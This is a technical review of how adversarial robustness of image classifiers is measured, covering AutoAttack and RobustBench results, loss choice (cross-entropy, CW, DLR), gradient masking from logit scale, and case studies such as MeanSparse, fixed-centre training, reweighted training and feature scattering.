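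Croce and Hein also separated the effect of the loss from that of the step rule. They attacked the 43 $\ell_\infty$ networks with 100 steps and five restarts and averaged the robust accuracy:

| Loss | PGD with momentum, step $\epsilon/4$ | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while the adaptive step size lowered it by only 0.8 to 1.9. However, about three quarters of the gap between cross-entropy and CW under Auto-PGD comes from three networks on which cross-entropy does far worse. On a typical network, the two losses differ by a point or two.

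The CW and DLR losses also performed similarly on most networks. But CW left accuracy as much as 21 points higher than DLR did, while DLR left it at most 5 points higher than CW did. Croce and Hein preferred DLR for this reason.

Ordinary PGD sometimes beat Auto-PGD, mainly on networks where a fixed step of $2\epsilon$ worked best. A step of that size can move a pixel value across its entire allowed range. Croce and Hein suspect that gradients are of little use on these networks and that PGD with steps this large works more like a random search.

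They separately tested three defences with random components, in nine configurations. The gradient of such a network changes from one run to the next, so they averaged 20 gradients for each Auto-PGD step. Accuracy fell below the published figure in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven.

These 49 networks are not a random sample of published defences. Several researchers didn't reply to requests for their models or couldn't supply them, and the missing models were probably no more robust than the rest. Some published figures came from only part of the test set, which could account for small differences.

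### The usual drop for an adversarially trained network

Most of the large drops were in networks with unusual training methods or added components. For ordinary adversarial training and its close variants, AutoAttack usually lowered the published robust accuracy by about 2 to 5 percentage points. Five CIFAR-10 networks, all tested at 8/255, are typical. Yair Carmon and colleagues trained the first with extra unlabelled images, Leslie Rice and colleagues stopped training the second early, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues started the third from a pre-trained network. The fourth comes from a software library by Engstrom and colleagues, and Dinghuai Zhang and colleagues trained the fifth with a faster version of PGD training.

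| Network | Published | Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.53% |
| Rice and colleagues | 58% | 57.00% | 53.42% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 57.4% | 57.23% | 54.92% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 53.29% | 51.72% | 49.25% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 47.98% | 46.15% | 44.83% |

For the first four models, a better search on cross-entropy explains less than half of the drop in accuracy. Most of the drop appeared only when AutoAttack targeted each wrong class using a loss other than cross-entropy.

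Recent networks show the same pattern. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) reports 52.99% accuracy for a PGD-trained 18-layer network under PGD-10. Accuracy fell to 51.82% under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, and to 48.33% under AutoAttack. Using fifty times as many PGD steps lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and AutoAttack lowered it by another 3.5. A TRADES network scored 54.25%, 52.77% and 50.16% on the same three tests.

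### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 today

This test grew into RobustBench, which now lists 99 CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation size of 8/255. It ranks them by their lowest accuracy under any attack the organisers know of, and also shows their accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Rank | Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
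| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8, 300 million synthetic images | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS, a mixture of two networks | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| 7 | The rank 4 network with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
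| 16 | Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The leader is a very large residual network that Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024. The newest entries on the list also date from that year. The best network in the 2020 sweep scored 59.53%, so the record rose by about 14 points in four years. An attacker can still make the leader misclassify a fifth of the test images without changing any pixel value by more than 8.

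RobustBench lists the same figure in both columns for 83 of the 99 networks, and the figures differ by at most 0.13 points for another 11. The remaining five have gaps of 0.37 to 11.10 points, and for most of them someone had designed an attack specifically for the defence. The agreement in the other rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that nobody has attacked further also gets the same figure twice.

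### Attacks after AutoAttack

On ImageNet, AutoAttack's nine target classes are an obvious place to look for missed errors. Melamed and colleagues argue that the classes with the highest scores aren't always the easiest to reach. Their method, MALT, ranks each candidate class $j$ against the current class $\ell$ by

$$\frac{z_j - z_\ell}{\|\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_\ell\|}$$

The numerator is the score gap the attacker has to close, and the denominator is how fast that gap closes as the image changes. Suppose "collie" trails "terrier" by 4 points and gains 1 point per unit of distance, while "container ship" trails by 6 and gains 3. The collie is 4 units away and the ship only 2, so the ship is the better target even though its score is lower. These distances are exact for a linear classifier under $\ell_2$ distance, but approximate for a neural network.

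MALT computes this score for the 100 classes the classifier ranks highest, then runs targeted Auto-PGD on the nine with the best scores. One of its successful attacks on ImageNet targeted a class that the classifier ranked 52nd. Across nine networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke and lowered accuracy by a further 0 to 0.07 percentage points. Swin-L's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.90% to 59.84%, a difference of three images in 5,000.

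MALT's more useful gain is in speed. On ImageNet it took about a fifth of AutoAttack's time, without using FAB or Square Attack. On CIFAR-10, choosing better targets can't reveal new errors, because AutoAttack already tries all nine wrong classes.

In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) changed the loss instead. Their Probability Margin Attack maximises $p_{\max} - p_y$, the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. It starts with only one of these terms, then switches to the full difference. On ten leading CIFAR-10 networks, this single attack came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack and took 3% of the time.

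For nine of the ten networks, adding 16 other attacks to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only another 0.07 to 0.18 points. By contrast, 100 steps of plain PGD on cross-entropy left these networks' accuracy 2.2 to 3.0 points higher than AutoAttack did.

The tenth network, which mixes the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one, behaved differently. The 17 attacks lowered its accuracy from 68.06% under AutoAttack to 67.07%. RobustBench still lists 68.06% as the best known result for it, so even that column can lag behind published results.

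Newer work has mostly made strong tests simpler or less computationally demanding. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that one attack, BETA, matches AutoAttack on leading RobustBench networks. Liu and colleagues propose an attack that first lowers the probability of the correct class, then raises that of the strongest wrong class by lowering the others. They report that it is stronger and more computationally efficient than earlier gradient attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

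For standard adversarially trained networks, test suites now give nearly the same results. Pan used AutoAttack and a second suite, the constraint-relaxation attack, on the CIFAR-10 networks trained with weight resets, and compared the results with published benchmark figures for three other methods. For each method, the two suites' figures differed by less than 0.1 points. On Pan's own networks, FAB and Square Attack found no errors that Auto-PGD had missed.

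Square Attack, which uses no gradients, still matters on less standard networks. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) adversarially trains image classifiers with reinforcement learning. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 3.5/255, the two Auto-PGD attacks reduced one such network's accuracy to 10.72%. FAB did not change this, but Square Attack lowered it to 8.94%.

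### MeanSparse, a defence that AutoAttack overrated

MeanSparse, the operation that Amini and colleagues add to trained networks, works on a network's inner responses just before each activation function. A pass over the training set gives the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel, and the operation then replaces every response within $\alpha\sigma$ of the mean by the mean itself:

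$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}} - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a channel has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and $\alpha$ is 0.2, every response between 0.9 and 1.1 becomes 1.0. The idea is that small variations near the mean carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them.

The operation also has a gradient of zero across that range. For a response of 1.05, a zero gradient implies that changing the response has no effect, although raising it to 1.11 would make the output jump from 1.0 to 1.11. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients but argue that the robustness is real. As evidence, they offer two tests on a small 18-layer network.

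The first test used Square Attack, which the masking can't disrupt. With $\alpha = 0.2$, accuracy under this attack rose from 57.37% to 60.30%. But Square Attack was weak on this network even without the modification, since Auto-PGD lowered the unmodified version's accuracy to 49.12%. The small gain under Square Attack is therefore little evidence of how the modified network would perform under a stronger attack.

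For the second test, they adapted PGD-50 to the defence. They added a penalty that discourages changes to the responses MeanSparse would block, so that the attack would concentrate on the others. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.33 points, from 53.89% to 53.56%, still above the unmodified network's 51.56%. However, the main part of the attack still computed its gradient through the masking operation, so it had the same limitation as before.

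To attack networks containing an operation without a usable gradient, the RobustBench evaluation used Auto-PGD with backward pass differentiable approximation, a technique from Athalye and colleagues. The attack runs the real network forwards, but replaces that operation with a similar one that has a usable gradient when computing the gradient. This lowered the accuracy of the RaWideResNet-70-16 network with MeanSparse to 68.94%, from 72.08% under AutoAttack.

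The same network without MeanSparse has a robust accuracy of 71.07%. Compared with that figure, adding MeanSparse appeared to gain one point under AutoAttack but lost two under the adapted attack.

The way Amini and colleagues chose $\alpha$ probably made the problem worse. They tried a range of values and kept one that gave high accuracy under attack without greatly reducing accuracy on unaltered images. If an operation masks gradients, this procedure may select the amount of masking that makes the test's attacks fail most often.

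### A minimum test or a sufficient one

Carlini and colleagues published detailed guidelines for testing defences in 2019, but some papers that tried to follow them still overestimated robustness. Croce and Hein therefore recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Attacks usually need tuning, and researchers may tune them badly when testing their own defences. AutoAttack needs no tuning, and it exposed 13 large overestimates without anyone studying how the defences worked.

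AutoAttack can also be very accurate. Two networks in the sweep and on RobustBench have mathematically proven lower bounds on their robust accuracy. The bound is 93.32% for the MNIST network, where AutoAttack measured 93.96%, and 32.24% for the CIFAR-10 network, where it measured 32.64%. The true values lie between the bounds and the measurements, so AutoAttack was off by at most 0.64 and 0.40 points. Both networks were built to make such proofs possible, which may also make them easier to attack well.

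The objection is that a defence can defeat any fixed list of attacks, even if its designers don't intend it to. Square Attack is AutoAttack's main safeguard against masked gradients, but it is coarse: on the five ordinary CIFAR-10 networks above, it left accuracy 7 to 10 points higher than the full set did. A defence that caused the gradient attacks to miss a few points' worth of errors could therefore go undetected, which is roughly what happened with MeanSparse.

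Stable Neural ODE, ranked 16th, is a similar case. It builds on an existing network with 66.56% robust accuracy and appeared to raise this to 71.28%. Evaluators then tested it on adversarial images made against the original network, which together with AutoAttack lowered its robust accuracy to 64.20%. The largest gap was for a network with a discontinuous activation function, where 30 restarts of Square Attack and another Auto-PGD run reduced robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

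Each of these attacks combined an existing kind of search with a simple fact about the defence, such as where its gradient vanishes or which network it came from. AutoAttack can't take such facts into account, so the evidence favours running it first and then adapting an attack to whatever the defence adds. Plain adversarial training gives an attacker little to adapt to, and years of new attacks have changed AutoAttack's figures for it by only a fraction of a point.

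Even as a minimum test, AutoAttack results are comparable only if everyone runs the same version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) shortens the runs from 100 steps to 40, drops FAB and uses a quarter of the test images. Its figures are about half a point higher than RobustBench's, which is more than the gap between some neighbouring networks in the ranking.

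## Networks on which the CW loss exposes what cross-entropy misses

Replacing cross-entropy made little difference on most networks in the AutoAttack sweep, but on a handful it reversed the conclusion about whether the network was robust. The clearest cases come from two papers. In *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019) trained a network by pushing its decision boundary away from the training images. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained networks to place each class near a fixed point, with and without adversarial training.

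Croce and Hein attacked these networks and many ordinary ones with PGD, using 100 steps, five restarts and a step size of a quarter of the budget. They ran the attack once on each loss, with a budget of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Unaltered images | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on the CW loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 61.86% | 60.72% |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 56.82% | 55.21% |
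| Engstrom and colleagues | 87.03% | 51.90% | 52.17% |
| Dinghuai Zhang and colleagues | 87.20% | 46.08% | 47.09% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.83% | 45.82% |
| Pang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 80.89% | 56.04% | 44.41% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 78.94% | 40.28% |
| Pang and colleagues, without adversarial training | 93.52% | 85.73% | 0.54% |

On the five ordinary adversarially trained networks, results under the two losses differ by less than two points. Cross-entropy is the stronger attack on three of them and the CW loss on two. On the last three networks, the gaps are 12, 39 and 85 points. The network in the bottom row has almost no robustness, but it would rank as the most robust of the eight if measured by cross-entropy alone.

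### How the gradient rounds to zero

The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so it can round to zero when a network is very confident. Networks usually run in 32-bit single precision, where the smallest positive number is about $10^{-45}$.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat logits of 120 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and −30 for "truck". The probability of "dog" is about $e^{-120}$, or $8\times10^{-53}$, and that of "truck" is smaller still. Both round to zero, so the whole cross-entropy gradient is zero and PGD can't move. A restart helps only if it lands on a point where the gap between the logits is much smaller.

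Dividing all the logits by 10 doesn't change the network's answer for any image. Here they become 12, 0 and −3, so the network still answers "cat". The probability of "dog" is now $e^{-12}$, about $6\times10^{-6}$, which single precision can represent. The gradient is tiny but nonzero, so PGD can use its sign to take a step of the normal size.

The gradient starts to degrade well before the gap reaches 120. One of its terms lowers the correct logit, with a weight of 1 minus the correct class's probability. Once the gap exceeds about 17, that probability rounds to 1 and the term becomes zero, leaving only the terms that raise the wrong logits. Those become zero at a gap of about 104, or about 17 in half precision, a 16-bit format that some fast training recipes use.

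Croce and Hein tested the effect of logit scale on the CIFAR-10 network of Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy each time, using 1,000 test images. With the original logits, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits changed none of the network's predictions, but it restored the gradient and brought the measured robustness far closer to its true value.

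Their main results show another sign of the same failure. On this network, six versions of PGD on cross-entropy, with step sizes from a tenth of the budget to twice the budget, all left accuracy at exactly 78.94%, as did Auto-PGD. An attack that never moves from its starting point gives the same result at every step size, so the random starting points probably caused most of the few errors these attacks found.

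### What the CW loss repairs

The gradient of the CW loss contains no probabilities, so the network's confidence can't shrink it. For the cat, the loss is −120 with the original logits and −12 after dividing them by 10. The gradient has the same sign in both cases, so PGD would take the same steps.

The CW loss still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. For instance, multiplying every logit by $10^{-40}$ might leave the largest distinguishable but round the pixel gradients to zero. Ordinary changes of scale don't affect PGD under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but they do affect the original Carlini-Wagner attack, which adds the loss to the size of the perturbation. If the logits are multiplied by 100, the constant balancing the two terms must be divided by 100.

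Making the loss fully independent of the logits' scale doesn't always strengthen the attack. The difference-of-logits-ratio loss is scale-invariant, but the same PGD attack with that loss left the network of Atzmon and colleagues with 51.99% accuracy, almost 12 points more than with the CW loss. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) proposes another scale-invariant form of PGD, on the grounds that PGD with cross-entropy gives unstable results.

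The CW loss can't help when the logits themselves have misleading gradients, as on a flat or very bumpy surface, and some networks withstand long attacks with both losses without being robust. Cross-entropy also has an advantage against defences with random components, because it keeps lowering the network's confidence in the correct class after an image crosses the decision boundary. An image that barely crosses on one run may cross back on the next.

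### A boundary pushed away from the training images

The method of Atzmon and colleagues trains a network by moving its decision boundary. For each training image, it finds a point on the boundary and measures its distance from the image. If the network classifies the image correctly but the boundary is closer than a chosen distance $\epsilon$, training pushes the boundary away from the image. If the network misclassifies the image, training pulls the boundary towards the image and past it. The loss for an image is zero once the image is on the correct side of the boundary and at least $\epsilon$ from it.

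This loss measures distances between images, so it does not directly control how large the logits are. Atzmon and colleagues attribute the weakness under the CW loss to large gradients at the boundary. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, since if the gap between the top two logits rises steeply from zero at the boundary, an image a short distance inside can have a gap of 100 or more.

The researchers found the problem themselves while revising the paper and published both figures. With 20 PGD steps on CIFAR-10, their 18-layer network kept 79.74% accuracy under cross-entropy and 43.17% under the CW loss. A network of the same design with ordinary adversarial training scored 47.29% and 46.58%. Their network's 32-point lead under cross-entropy therefore became a deficit of about three points under the CW loss. AutoAttack later lowered its accuracy from 43.17% to 40.22%, a drop of normal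 size.

The training method alone doesn't explain the gap. A smaller CIFAR-10 network trained the same way scored 38.45% under cross-entropy and 38.54% under the CW loss. The researchers suspect that the 18-layer network did relatively badly because they hadn't adapted their method to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's inner responses using statistics from the whole batch. They don't say whether this also caused the gap between the losses.

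On MNIST the gap was small, with 99.23% accuracy under PGD-40 on cross-entropy and 97.35% on the CW loss, but transferred images showed that the cross-entropy attack was weak. Images that fooled three other networks, one of them with no adversarial training, all reduced accuracy more than the direct cross-entropy attack did. With the CW loss, the direct attack was stronger than all three transfer attacks, as a direct attack should be.

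### Fixed centres for each class

Pang and colleagues argued that training on cross-entropy spreads the features of a class's images too thinly, where an image's features are the numbers that the network's last inner layer computes for it. They instead fixed one centre $\mu_i$ per class in this feature space and trained the network to minimise the squared distance between an image's features and the centre for its class. The network then assigns a new image to the class whose centre is nearest to the image's features.

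In the version they tested most, every centre lies 10 units from the origin and the centres are as far apart as possible. For ten classes, the squared distance between any two is

$$\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2 = 2\cdot 10^2\left(1+\tfrac{1}{9}\right) \approx 222$$

If the logit for each class is minus the squared distance to its centre, an image exactly on the correct class's centre has a logit of 0 for that class and −222 for every other class. The better the training works, the closer the gap gets to 222, which is more than twice the gap single precision can handle. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) inspected such a network in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and found that its largest logit tended to be near 0 and the others near −200.

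Pang and colleagues knew that cross-entropy didn't suit their networks, so they wrote an attack that instead increased the distance from the correct class's centre. Under 50 steps of PGD on this loss, they reported 31.4% accuracy for a 110-layer network without adversarial training and 55.0% for a 32-layer network with it. They also tried 100 and 200 steps and found that accuracy had already converged. But PGD on the CW loss reduced the 110-layer network's accuracy to 0.54%.

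A plausible reason is that the features can move away from the correct centre without getting closer to any other centre. The label then stays the same, even when more steps move the features further.

The appendix of the same paper contains a better loss. It subtracts the squared distance to the correct centre from the squared distance to the nearest wrong one, which is the CW loss up to sign and a constant factor. Pang and colleagues used it only in the original Carlini-Wagner attack, which measures how large a change is needed to fool the network, so it didn't affect their robust accuracies. But the results did suggest that their 32-layer network was vulnerable. Fooling it took an average $\ell_2$ change of 0.17, compared with 0.07 for an ordinary network and at least 0.63 for adversarially trained ones.

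They also ran a black-box attack called SPSA, which estimates gradients from small random changes to the image. Accuracy fell from 57% to 37% as they gave it more samples, close to the result of a short PGD attack. They took this as evidence against gradient masking. But SPSA maximised the same distance loss as PGD, so the agreement suggests only that both attacks optimised that loss about equally well.

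Tramèr and colleagues first tried dividing the logits by a large constant, but accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%, so rounding was not the whole problem. One possible explanation is geometric. When the logits are small, cross-entropy gives all nine wrong classes nearly equal weight, and because the centres are evenly spread, the pulls towards them mostly cancel, leaving a push from the correct centre towards the origin. The features must move 10 units in that direction before the label changes, whereas 7.5 units would be enough on a straight line to a single wrong centre.

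Tramèr and colleagues' next attack minimised the distance to each wrong centre in turn and reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. Pang and colleagues had used the same loss in their targeted tests, but apparently with only one target per image, and a 32-layer network kept 26.6% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues then asked, as an exercise for the reader, whether PGD on the CW loss could also bring accuracy close to zero. Croce and Hein showed that it can, reducing accuracy to 0.54% without any knowledge of the centres.

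With adversarial training, the method produced real robustness, but less than Pang and colleagues reported. AutoAttack measured 43.48% robust accuracy instead of 55.0%, slightly below the 44.04% of the much larger challenge network from Mądry and colleagues. The two designs differ too much to compare the training losses fairly. Still, the original evidence for the new loss was a 1.1-point lead over ordinary adversarial training under PGD-50, which is far smaller than the error in the measurement.

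### The dispute over reweighted training

Multiplying the logits can also expose a weakness, even though it makes vanishing gradients more likely. The example is a method that Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020). They argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every adversarial image, so training should concentrate on images near the decision boundary. As a rough measure of distance, they count the number of PGD steps $\kappa$, out of at most $K$, for which the network keeps the correct label. The weight of the image in the training loss is then

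$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant the trainer chooses. With $\lambda = 0$ and $K = 10$, an image that the network already gets wrong has a weight of almost 1, and one that falls after five steps has a weight of 0.5. An image that survives all ten has a weight of 0.00005, so training practically ignores it.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained the network on CIFAR-10 and multiplied its logits by 10 before attacking it. They used PGD-20 and PGD+, a stronger version with 40 steps and five restarts that counts an image as broken if any step succeeds.

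| Attack at a budget of 0.031 | Ordinary adversarial training | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20, as published | 46.73% | 53.76% |
| PGD-20, logits × 10 | 52.61% | 43.89% |
| PGD+, as published | 46.08% | 50.32% |
| PGD+, logits × 10 | 49.96% | 43.27% |

Hitaj and colleagues tried scaling factors from 0.01 to 100. The unscaled attack was the strongest against the ordinary network, while a factor of 10 was the strongest against the reweighted one. Comparing the lowest figure for each network, the reweighted one trails by about three points, whereas it led by about four under PGD+.

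Two results suggest that Zhang and colleagues' reweighted network is robust. During the public review of their paper, they suggested a test with 200 very small PGD steps, which barely lowered the network's accuracy. Hitaj and colleagues consider this result falsely reassuring because the extra steps follow the gradient of the same unscaled loss. The stronger evidence is that a version trained with extra unlabelled images kept 59% accuracy under AutoAttack. But Carmon and colleagues' earlier network, trained with the same kind of extra images and no reweighting, scored 59.53%. The reweighted network was therefore clearly robust, but no more robust than the earlier one.

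Hitaj and colleagues say their attack works by restoring vanished gradients, and cite Croce and Hein's rescaling test. That explanation doesn't really work, since Croce and Hein restored the gradient by dividing the logits, whereas this attack multiplies them. The weights in the cross-entropy gradient explain the attack better. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 2, the runner-up 1.5 and the other eight classes 1 each. The runner-up then receives only 17% of the weight that the gradient gives to wrong classes, and the rest goes to classes that are further behind. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the runner-up's share to 95%, which makes the attack nearly the same as PGD on the CW loss.

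This requires the reweighted network to have small gaps between its logits. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) found such gaps in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*. They plotted the gap between the correct logit and the largest other logit for adversarial versions of the CIFAR-10 training images. Ordinary adversarial training produced two groups, with large gaps for easy images and gaps near zero for hard ones. Reweighted training and three related methods produced a single peak near zero. These four methods had reduced the gaps for easy images without increasing them for hard ones. Almost all of them were more robust than ordinary adversarial training under PGD-20 but less robust under the full AutoAttack.

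Kanai and colleagues attribute the lost robustness to the small gaps. They prove that no perturbation within the budget can change the label if the gap on the unaltered image is at least $(L_{\hat{k}} + L_y)\,\epsilon$, where $L_y$ limits how fast the correct logit can change with the image and $L_{\hat{k}}$ is the largest such limit for any class. However, dividing every logit by 10 shrinks both sides of this condition equally, so a small gap alone doesn't make a network fragile. Small gaps do make cross-entropy a poor loss for the attacker to maximize, which is enough to explain why these networks looked more robust under PGD than they were.

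## Feature scattering and other networks that passed both PGD-100 and CW-100

PGD on the CW loss was enough to reveal the weakness of the networks from Atzmon and colleagues and from Pang and colleagues. A few other networks kept high accuracy under 100 steps of PGD on either loss but lost much of it under a different attack. The best documented is a CIFAR-10 network from *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019). They reported 68.6% robust accuracy under PGD-100 and 60.6% under CW-100, but the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.64%.

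### Perturbing a batch without its labels

Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang, who also developed bilateral training, wanted to prevent label leaking, in which a perturbation reveals the correct label. They also argued that pushing each image towards the nearest decision boundary ignores other directions and how the images relate to each other.

Their method, feature scattering, perturbs a whole batch at once and doesn't use the labels to do so. It compares the network's outputs just before the softmax, the step that produces probabilities. If $f(x_i)$ is this output for clean image $i$ and $f(x'_j)$ is the output for perturbed image $j$, the cost of matching the two is one minus their cosine similarity:

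$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{f(x_i)\cdot f(x'_j)}{\|f(x_i)\|\,\|f(x'_j)\|}$$

The distance between the two batches is the cost of the cheapest way to match them, known as the optimal-transport distance:

$$D = \min_{T}\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

With $n$ equally weighted images, $T_{ij}$ is the weight moved from clean image $i$ to perturbed image $j$, and every row and column of $T$ sums to $1/n$. Suppose a batch contains a cat and a truck, and the perturbation swaps their features exactly. Each image's features have changed a lot, but $D$ is zero because the optimal plan matches the clean cat with the perturbed truck and the clean truck with the perturbed cat. To raise $D$, the perturbation has to move the features away from those of the clean batch as a whole.

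The training problem is then

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x'_i, y_i) \quad\text{where } x'_1,\dots,x'_n \text{ maximise } D \text{ within the budget}$$

Zhang and Wang start each image at a random point within a budget of 8, take one step of size 8 along the sign of the gradient of $D$, and update the weights on the resulting image. They use the labels only in the weight update. They also use label smoothing of 0.5, which moves about half of each label's weight from the correct class to the others.

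In the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, the attacker maximises the same loss that the trainer minimises. Feature scattering maximises $D$ instead, and the images that do this may not have the highest loss. Even a perfect solution to the inner problem therefore wouldn't show whether the network resists the worst perturbation.

### The reported results

Zhang and Wang compared their feature scattering network with an ordinary PGD-trained one, both 28-layer wide residual networks. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the feature scattering network had 90.0% accuracy and the PGD-trained one had 85.7%.

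| Attack steps | Feature scattering, PGD | Feature scattering, CW | PGD training, PGD | PGD training, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.9% | 62.6% | 45.1% | 45.9% |
| 20 | 70.5% | 62.4% | 44.9% | 45.7% |
| 40 | 70.3% | 62.1% | 44.8% | 45.6% |
| 100 | 68.6% | 60.6% | 44.8% | 45.4% |

They described the accuracy of both networks as fairly stable as the number of steps grew. But under PGD, feature scattering's accuracy fell by 0.6 points between 10 and 40 steps and by 1.7 points between 40 and 100, so it was falling faster per step over the last interval tested.

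A clearer warning was that the feature-scattering network's measured robustness depended heavily on which loss the attack used. The CW loss was about 8 points stronger than cross-entropy on this network, but slightly weaker on the PGD-trained network at every attack length.

The results on the other datasets gave more reason to doubt the network's robustness. On SVHN, increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 cut its accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%. Its lead over the PGD-trained network shrank from 15.0 points to 6.0, and was 3.5 under CW-100. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 46.2% under PGD-100 but 30.6% under CW-100, while the PGD-trained network scored 22.3% and 23.0%, respectively.

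Zhang and Wang credited the gain mainly to the scattering step. When they generated the perturbations from the labels instead and kept everything else the same, accuracy under CW-100 was 50.3%, about ten points lower. But the CW-100 figure for feature scattering turned out to be 24 points too high, so this comparison can't show how much scattering contributed to real robustness.

### Passing the checks for masked gradients

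Zhang and Wang tested for gradient masking with adversarial images made on other networks. PGD-20 images from an undefended network left accuracy at 89.0%, and those from a second network trained with feature scattering left it at 81.6%. Both attacks were much weaker than PGD on the network itself.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, later put the same network through all five checks that Athalye and colleagues recommend, and it passed:

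- PGD was stronger than one-step FGSM.
- PGD with no effective limit on the perturbation fooled the network on every image.
- Raising the limit also raised the success rate.
- Neither transferred images nor the black-box attack SPSA did better than PGD.
- For 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, 100,000 random points per image turned up no adversarial examples.

The fourth check was sound in principle, but a stronger black-box attack would have changed its result. In tests by Croce and Hein, the black-box Square Attack reduced the network's accuracy to 59.12%, while a single run of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy reduced it only to 64.42%.

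### What other attacks found

Croce and Hein attacked the released network with 100 PGD steps and five restarts, using three losses and three step sizes:

| Loss | Step $\epsilon/10$ | Step $\epsilon/4$ | Step $2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% |
| CW | 55.98% | 55.30% | 48.59% |
| Difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) | 55.69% | 54.73% | 46.57% |

The lowest of these nine figures is about ten points above AutoAttack's. Most of the remaining drop came from attacks that target one wrong class at a time. Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss reduced accuracy to 37.29%, and FAB reduced it to 38.48%. AutoAttack's four attacks combined reduced it to 36.64%.

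An independent test found almost the same accuracy with a different method. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, measured 68.81% accuracy under PGD-100 and 58.46% under 30 steps on the CW loss, but only 37.45% under an attack on the network's features. That attack was slightly weaker than PGD-100 on their own PGD-trained network, so it isn't stronger against every network.

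Running ordinary PGD with more steps and restarts would not have found this. Ma and colleagues ran it for 400 steps with 100 restarts on 1,000 images, or 40,000 gradient computations per image, and accuracy was still 64.10%. AutoAttack's targeted Auto-PGD uses only 900 steps per image.

### Why aiming at one class helped

The CW loss targets the wrong class with the highest score, but the attacker may be unable to raise that score above the correct class's. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* with one pixel and three classes. Moving the pixel to the right raises the score of class 1, but never above that of the correct class, while moving it to the left lets class 2 overtake the correct class within the budget.

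PGD on the CW loss goes right from half of the starting points and fails there. With two random starts it succeeds 75% of the time. Their attack, MultiTargeted, instead uses the loss

$$z_t - z_y$$

and changes the target class $t$ at each restart until it has tried every wrong class. The run aimed at class 2 goes left from any starting point, so two runs always succeed.

This generalises to any network whose logits are linear functions of the pixels within the budget. The difference between two linear functions is also linear, so it has no local peak where a search could get stuck. The CW loss is the maximum of several such functions, and that maximum can have separate peaks in different corners. Gowal and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, MultiTargeted finds an optimal perturbation with one run per wrong class.

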